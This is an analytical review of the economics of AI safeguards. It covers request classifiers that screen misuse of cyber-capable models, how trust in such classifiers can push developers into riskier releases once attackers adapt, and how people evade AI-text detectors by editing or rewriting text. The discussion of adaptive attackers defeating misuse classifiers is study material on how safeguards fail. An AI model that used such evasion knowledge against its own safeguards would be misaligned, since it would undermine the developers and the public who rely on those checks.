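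Five copies of GPT-5.1, each playing a different kind of security expert, estimated the chances of success behind these results from published test scores. A head start remained the best policy in 80% to 95% of simulations that allowed for disagreement among their estimates. But copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, so the simulations may understate the uncertainty. The length of the head start also depends on an assumed cost of delay.

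The model also assumes that attackers stay a generation behind until the developer releases the new model. Twenty-four weeks is about five and a half months, and open-weight models may catch up in four to seven. Commey gives a formula for the chance that a defender has protection in place before an adversary finds a substitute and before the head start ends:

μ/(μ+λ) · (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)T)),

where μ is the rate at which defenders put protection in place. With his illustrative values of 2.5 for μ and 0.95 for λ, a 24-week head start succeeds about 58% of the time. Even an unlimited one would succeed only 72% of the time, because some adversaries find a substitute first.

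A request classifier could give defenders a similar advantage without delaying release, if it reliably answered defenders and refused attackers. Landolt and colleagues leave such safeguards for future work. The classifier would need a high detection ratio for requests about real attacks, which is where Hugging Face had trouble. If it refused both sides equally often, it would hinder both without giving defenders an advantage.

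### Do trusted classifiers lead to riskier releases?

Email recipients may check messages less when they trust the filter. Similarly, an AI developer that trusts its classifier may release a more capable model, test it less thoroughly or offer it to more people. The classifier could then lower welfare even if it reduced the harm from every model that the developer would have released without it.

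This can happen through developers' policies. Landolt and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each define levels of capability at which they must add safeguards or withhold a model. Under such a policy, a good enough classifier can lead a developer to release a model it would otherwise withhold. The policies are meant to allow this, and it does no harm if the safeguards work as well as the developer believes.

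Suppose that a successful misuse does a million times as much harm as a legitimate request does good, as in the right-hand column of the welfare table. Without a classifier, welfare would be −400,000 per 100,000 requests, so a developer that cares about all the harm withholds its model. It then builds a classifier that stops 95% of misuse in tests and wrongly refuses 5% of legitimate requests. The developer expects welfare of 70,000, so it releases the model. But if attackers adapt and the classifier stops only 60% of misuse, welfare is −105,000. Everyone else would have been better off if the classifier had done badly enough in tests that the developer kept withholding the model.

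**A developer may also release an AI too soon even if it doesn't overestimate its classifier.** In Commey's model, a developer may count only part of the harm its AI does to others. Suppose it receives the full benefit of legitimate use but counts only a quarter of the harm. With a false alarm rate of 5%, the developer gains from releasing the AI once the classifier stops more than 24% of misuse, but society gains only once it stops more than 81%. If the classifier improves from stopping 20% of misuse to stopping 60%, the developer releases the AI instead of withholding it, and welfare falls from 0 to −105,000.

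Commey points out that private incentives can also make developers too restrictive. A company that sells access to its model profits from keeping control and may ignore how wider access would benefit defenders. It is therefore unclear whether developers release too much or too little overall.

The argument depends on what the developer would have done without the classifier. If competition would have led the developer to release the model anyway, a classifier that stops 60% of misuse raises welfare from −400,000 to −105,000, a gain of 295,000. If the developer would have withheld the model, the same classifier lowers welfare by 105,000. In this example, the classifier does harm on average only if there was more than about a 74% chance that the developer would have withheld the model without it.

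There is little direct evidence about that chance. Developers do not usually publish what they would have done with a weaker classifier, and outsiders see only the models they release. Developers could provide better evidence by recording, before they test their safeguards, how well the safeguards must work for a release to go ahead. Outsiders could then see whether developers later lowered that standard, and compare the test results with the misuse developers later found.

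The damage from a mistaken release also depends on whether the developer can reverse it. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can tighten the classifier or withdraw the model when it finds attackers are getting through. If it has published the weights, it can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

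## Detectors of AI-generated content

Some classifiers screen finished work instead of requests, to estimate whether a person or an AI model produced a text or picture. Schools, academic conferences and grant agencies run text detectors such as GPTZero and Pangram on submissions.

Most of the people these detectors screen are students, applicants and researchers, not attackers, and an AI-written essay does far less harm than a cyberattack. A teacher may want students to use AI less because they learn by writing, while a journal may care only about the quality of its papers. A detector changes how people write, and it can serve one of these aims while defeating the other. Labels on detected content can also change how much readers trust unlabeled content.

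### How authors respond to a detector

*LLM Detection as an Intervention* (Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg, 2026) models authors who know that a detector will check their work. The detector measures one attribute of a text, such as how often it contains stock phrases typical of AI models, and flags the text if the attribute exceeds a threshold. Each author chooses what share α of the work to give to a language model, then how much to edit the result to reduce the attribute. The author's payoff is

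Q − β − γ·(1−α) − C,

where Q is the quality of the text, β is the penalty if the detector flags it (zero if it passes), γ is the cost of writing everything by hand, and C is the effort of editing. Quality depends partly on the attribute and partly on things the detector doesn't measure, such as the arguments. AI text always has more of the attribute than the author's own writing. The model also assumes that editing takes more effort than the improvement is worth, so nobody edits unless there is a detector.

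### Why a detector can increase AI use

Theorem 1 shows that, for some editing costs, a penalty on AI-sounding text makes some authors use AI more rather than less.

Suppose an author's own essays each contain 4 stock phrases, and each phrase lowers quality by 1. An AI model's essays each contain 10, but their arguments are better by 3. Writing an essay by hand takes 2 units of effort. Editing one takes 6 units for a close read, plus 0.5 for each phrase removed. The detector flags any essay that contains a stock phrase.

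| What the author does | Quality | Cost of writing | Cost of editing | Payoff before any penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes by hand | 16 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| Uses AI | 13 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Writes by hand and edits | 20 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Uses AI and edits | 23 | 0 | 11 | 12 |

Without a detector, the author writes by hand, only to avoid AI's stock phrases. With a detector, unedited essays are penalized, and if the penalty is greater than 2, the author does best to use AI for everything and edit out the phrases. Because the author now has to read the essay closely anyway, removing the AI's six additional phrases takes only 3 units of effort, while leaving them in would lower quality by 6.

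A harsher penalty would not help, because the edited essay passes the detector. The author is worse off by 2, but the essay's quality rises from 16 to 23, which might still please a journal. A teacher who wanted less AI use would get more of it.

Jagadeesan and colleagues also show when AI use cannot rise. If editing is impossible, authors can avoid detection only by using AI less. If the attribute makes the text better, as good spelling does, editing it away gives them no new reason to use AI. AI use also can't rise if each further reduction takes at least as much effort in a text that began with more of the attribute. The example breaks this last condition because removing more phrases takes little effort after the first close reading.

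### Why quality can fall

Theorem 3 shows that some authors produce worse work even when the detector penalises something bad. The penalty makes them give up AI help whose benefits outweighed the flaws it brought.

Now suppose an author's own essays have no stock phrases and a quality of 20. The AI's arguments are better by 15, but its 10 stock phrases lower quality by 10, so its essays have a quality of 25. Writing by hand still lowers the author's payoff by 2, and removing a phrase lowers it by 3. Without a detector, the author uses AI for everything.

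A detector then flags essays with more than 4 stock phrases, and flagged authors receive a penalty of 10. Editing the AI's essay down to 4 phrases would lower the author's payoff by 18, so the author instead gives the AI only 40% of the work. The essay now has 4 stock phrases but loses most of the AI's better arguments, and its quality falls from 25 to 22.

Other authors write better essays under the same detector. If the AI's arguments are better by only 5 but writing by hand takes 7 units of effort, an author who faces no detector uses AI to save time and hands in an essay of quality 15. With the detector, this author also cuts AI use to 40%, and quality rises to 18. An institution would need to know which kind of author is more common to predict the overall effect.

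Penalising a good attribute has a more obvious drawback. If readers or software treat polished prose as a sign of AI, writers have a reason to make their prose worse. Jagadeesan and colleagues point to tools that insert typos for this purpose. A detector of this kind can't increase AI use in their model, but it can lead people to damage good writing.

*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) examines 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. The programme banned AI, but by 2025 GPTZero classified at least one essay as AI-written for 56% of applicants. Essays had improved since the release of ChatGPT, mostly in grammar, style and clarity, so a detector that persuaded applicants to stop using AI might make their essays worse. The programme could still want one, because it reads essays partly to learn how well applicants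 write without help.

### The attribute rises, then falls

As one would expect, the detected attribute never falls when authors gain access to AI and never rises when they then face a detector (Theorem 4). AI text has more of the attribute, and at first nobody edits it out. The detector then gives authors above the threshold a reason to reduce it, while those below change nothing. In the second example, stock phrases rise from 0 to 10 with access to AI, then fall to 4 with the detector.

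Jagadeesan and colleagues looked for this pattern in computer science abstracts on arXiv, a public archive of research papers. They sampled 3,000 abstracts a month from 2013 to 2025 and examined nine overlapping three-year windows. In each window, they picked the 100 words whose frequency changed most sharply and had an AI model sort them into style words, such as "delves", and topic words, such as "hallucinations". A word counted as rising and then falling if its frequency peaked at 1.5 times its starting level or more, ended at least 5% below the peak, and did not change direction too often.

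In the 2022–2025 window, an average of 26.4 of the 100 words were style words whose use rose and then fell, compared with at most 0.6 in each of the eight earlier windows. Topic words showed no comparable jump, with 9.2 following the pattern in the last window and 10.2 in the one before. The result held when the researchers changed the cut-offs or used a different AI model to sort the words.

The pattern fits the theorem, but it doesn't show that fear of detection caused the fall. Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge that newer AI models may use these words less. The pattern also doesn't show that researchers stopped using AI. In the first example, stock phrases disappear just when the author starts using AI for everything, so a journal that counted such phrases would mistake the change for a success.

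### How this differs from a surge in attacks

In Ball and colleagues' model, a better filter can lower welfare because attackers send more (Theorem 6.2). Here, the harm arises without anyone sending more. It comes from penalising a proxy, a feature that tends to accompany AI use but that authors can change without changing how they use AI.

Jagadeesan and colleagues also make a different comparison, between a detector and no detector, so they do not show that a more accurate detector can do more harm than a less accurate one. Their analysis suggests that fewer false alarms would help, because an author whose usual text would pass the detector has no reason to change how they write. The author in the first example switches to AI only because the detector also flags essays written by hand. If it flagged only AI text, this author would keep writing by hand, although someone who already used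 AI for part of the work might still decide to use it for more.

The model assumes that authors know exactly where the threshold is, and that removing a stock phrase takes the same effort whether a person or an AI wrote it. Real authors often have to guess what a detector looks for, so some may edit far more than they need to, and others may give up AI help that would have passed.

### What strict rules cost honest people

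Research on strategic classification studies people who change how they appear to a classifier to get a favourable decision. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives an example in which applicants have scores from 1 to 100, and those with 50 or more are qualified. Applicants can raise their scores without becoming more qualified, but each added point uses up a third of the benefit of being accepted.

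If the institution accepts everyone with a score of 50 or more, applicants at 48 and 49 push their scores up and get in. If it raises the bar to 52, an applicant at 49 would need three more points, which would take as much effort as acceptance is worth, so they have no reason to try. Every decision is now correct, but qualified applicants at 50 and 51 also have to inflate their scores, with effort equal to two-thirds and one-third of the value of acceptance, respectively, to get what they already deserved.

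*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines the social burden as the average cost that qualified people must incur to be accepted. It proves that, for a broad class of cost functions, an institution that becomes more accurate by raising its bar against gaming also increases the social burden. If the institution commits to a rule first, the best rule for it imposes the highest burden among the rules worth considering. If the institution and the applicants choose at the same time, there can be equilibria with a lower bar, which are easier on applicants.

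The burden can fall unevenly. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores and found that black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. If raising a score by a point is equally hard for everyone, a higher bar burdens creditworthy black borrowers more, and the gap widens as the bar rises. Similarly, they note that if an employer treats grammatical mistakes as a sign of carelessness, qualified non-native speakers look worse than equally qualified native speakers.

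Honest authors face the same kind of burden from AI detectors. In the first example, an author who insisted on writing without AI would have to spend 8 on editing to make the text look human-written.

Better detection can reduce the burden if it catches the gaming itself. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) models lenders and borrowers who adjust their behaviour over many rounds. When lenders can't tell false information from true, they tend to become strict, and good borrowers bear a heavy burden to meet their standards. This burden falls as lenders get better at detecting false information. But retraining the classifier faster can lead to a state in which most unqualified borrowers cheat.

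### When a less precise rule works better

Small amounts of gaming are worthwhile because a single point can decide whether someone is accepted. Braverman and Garg show that an institution can sometimes do better by making its decisions partly random. In the example with scores, it could accept everyone with 51 or more, two-thirds of those with 50, and one-third of those with 49. Another point then raises the chance of acceptance by at most a third, which is only enough to offset the effort of getting it, so nobody gains by inflating a score.

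With one applicant at each score, this random rule makes an average of 0.67 wrong decisions. The bar of 52 makes none, but qualified applicants waste a total effort of 1 to clear it. If a wrong decision is given the same weight as the value of acceptance, the random rule is slightly better. In *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025), the best random rule is never less accurate than the best fixed rule and is sometimes more accurate.

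Like the email provider, the institution has difficulty committing to its policy. Once applicants stop inflating their scores, the institution can see who is qualified and would rather accept exactly those people. If applicants expect this, they start inflating their scores again. The law may also require identical decisions for identical applicants.

Braverman and Garg therefore suggest making the information less precise. A university that receives only approximate test scores can't break a promise to ignore small differences between them. In some of their examples, blurring the scores makes decisions more accurate, and it can also make them equally accurate for groups that differ in how easily they can game the scores.

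A school could apply the same idea to AI detectors by checking work more closely as the detector's score rises, instead of punishing everyone above a cut-off. A student would then gain little by removing one more phrase to lower the score. Neither paper tests such a policy, and students might find it harder to understand than a fixed rule.

### How often detectors are wrong

The best text detectors now rarely flag human writing, but they miss more AI text in some settings than others. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages that the study treats as human-written because they come from a control period. A freely available model flagged 1,593 of them. The next table adds each detector's results on non-English AI text.

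| Detector | Human web pages flagged | Non-English AI texts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram 4 | 0.01% | 71% |
| Freely available model | 7.9% | 36% |

Other tests also found low false alarm rates. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human and 200 AI texts, and neither made a mistake. That sample is small, and a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts would still have about a 13% chance of flagging none of the 200. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) used 9,687 human documents and found false alarm rates near zero for general-purpose language models, the best of which now match specialised detectors.

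It is harder to know how much AI-generated text goes undetected. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared an older version of Pangram with GPTZero on 1,000 news articles. Pangram classified 500 of them as AI-generated, and GPTZero classified 108 of those 500 as human-written. The opposite disagreement occurred only 10 times. At least one detector was wrong about each of these 118 articles.

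Authors can also rewrite AI text to avoid detection. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram gave high scores to many AI versions of academic texts, but most of those versions no longer scored high after being rewritten. A detection rate measured on unedited text is therefore a poor guide to how often a detector catches authors who try to evade it.

Image detectors are less reliable. *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026) tested ten of them on 600 AI-generated or edited images related to public events and 638 genuine photographs. All ten did worse than their average in other tests, and for 37% of the AI images, at least three-quarters of the detectors tested classified the image as real. *How Noise Benefits AI-generated Image Detection* (2025) reports that on realistic collections of images, most methods are around 60% accurate and the better methods are over 80% accurate. Random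 guessing would be 50% accurate on a collection with equal numbers of real and AI images.

An image detector's false alarm rate depends heavily on the images used to train it. In *SSAFE* (2026), a detector wrongly flagged about 70% of modern photographs when trained on one set of images and under 2% when trained on another. The version with 70% false alarms also detected every image from one popular generator, so it would have looked excellent in a test on AI images alone.

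Detectors also go out of date. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) tested several detectors on about 21,700 social media images from 2023 to 2025. They caught a smaller share of AI images each year, while their false alarm rates on genuine photographs stayed fairly stable, so the detection ratio fell.

### Who bears the false alarms

With essays, unlike the most serious kinds of misuse, a false alarm usually does more harm than a miss, because a falsely accused student can lose a degree, while a missed AI essay means one undeserved grade. Suppose a false accusation is 20 times as bad as a miss. The break-even detection ratio is then 180 if 10% of essays are AI-written, and 20 if half are. If the rates in the table applied to essays, Pangram's ratio would be about 7,000 and the freely available model's about 5, so a school that used the free model would do more harm than good in both cases.

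Even a low false alarm rate adds up for people who submit a lot of work. At 1%, a student who writes 40 honest essays has about a one in three chance of being falsely accused at least once, if the errors are independent. But the errors may fall repeatedly on the same students, because some people's natural style resembles that of AI models. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* found that texts with more academic vocabulary and longer words tended to get higher scores from Pangram and GPTZero, with correlations of about 0.3.

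The evidence on whether detectors wrongly flag people writing in a second language has changed. Jagadeesan and colleagues cite research from 2023 in which detectors misclassified the work of non-native English writers. Isley and colleagues, who counted only GPTZero's high-confidence verdicts, found no sign of a higher false alarm rate for international applicants or for those who took English tests. GPTZero flagged almost no essays from the three years before ChatGPT, whoever wrote them. These results are reassuring about one leading detector, but a school that uses a weaker one can't rely on them.

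Some disputed flags come from disagreement about how much AI help makes a text AI-written, rather than from a detector's mistake about the text. A student who has an AI model correct an essay's grammar may still consider the essay human-written, while a teacher may not. Detector benchmarks also differ on this. According to *Frontier models need only one text*, some count any human text that has passed through a language model as AI prose, even if only about 2% of the words changed. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only above a certain amount of editing. An institution has to decide how much AI help it allows before it can define a false alarm.

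Even without a detector, readers guess which texts are AI-written, and they sometimes suspect honest writers. The programme that Isley and colleagues studied did not screen applications with software. In an experiment, its admissions officers rated up to 100 essays each, about half of them AI-written according to GPTZero. If GPTZero was right, the officers suspected roughly 72% of the AI essays and 34% of the human ones, a detection ratio of about 2. They also gave lower marks to essays they suspected, a difference that remained after the researchers adjusted for quality and for whether AI had written the essays. An honest applicant who sounded like an AI model could therefore lose marks without learning of the suspicion or having a chance to answer it.
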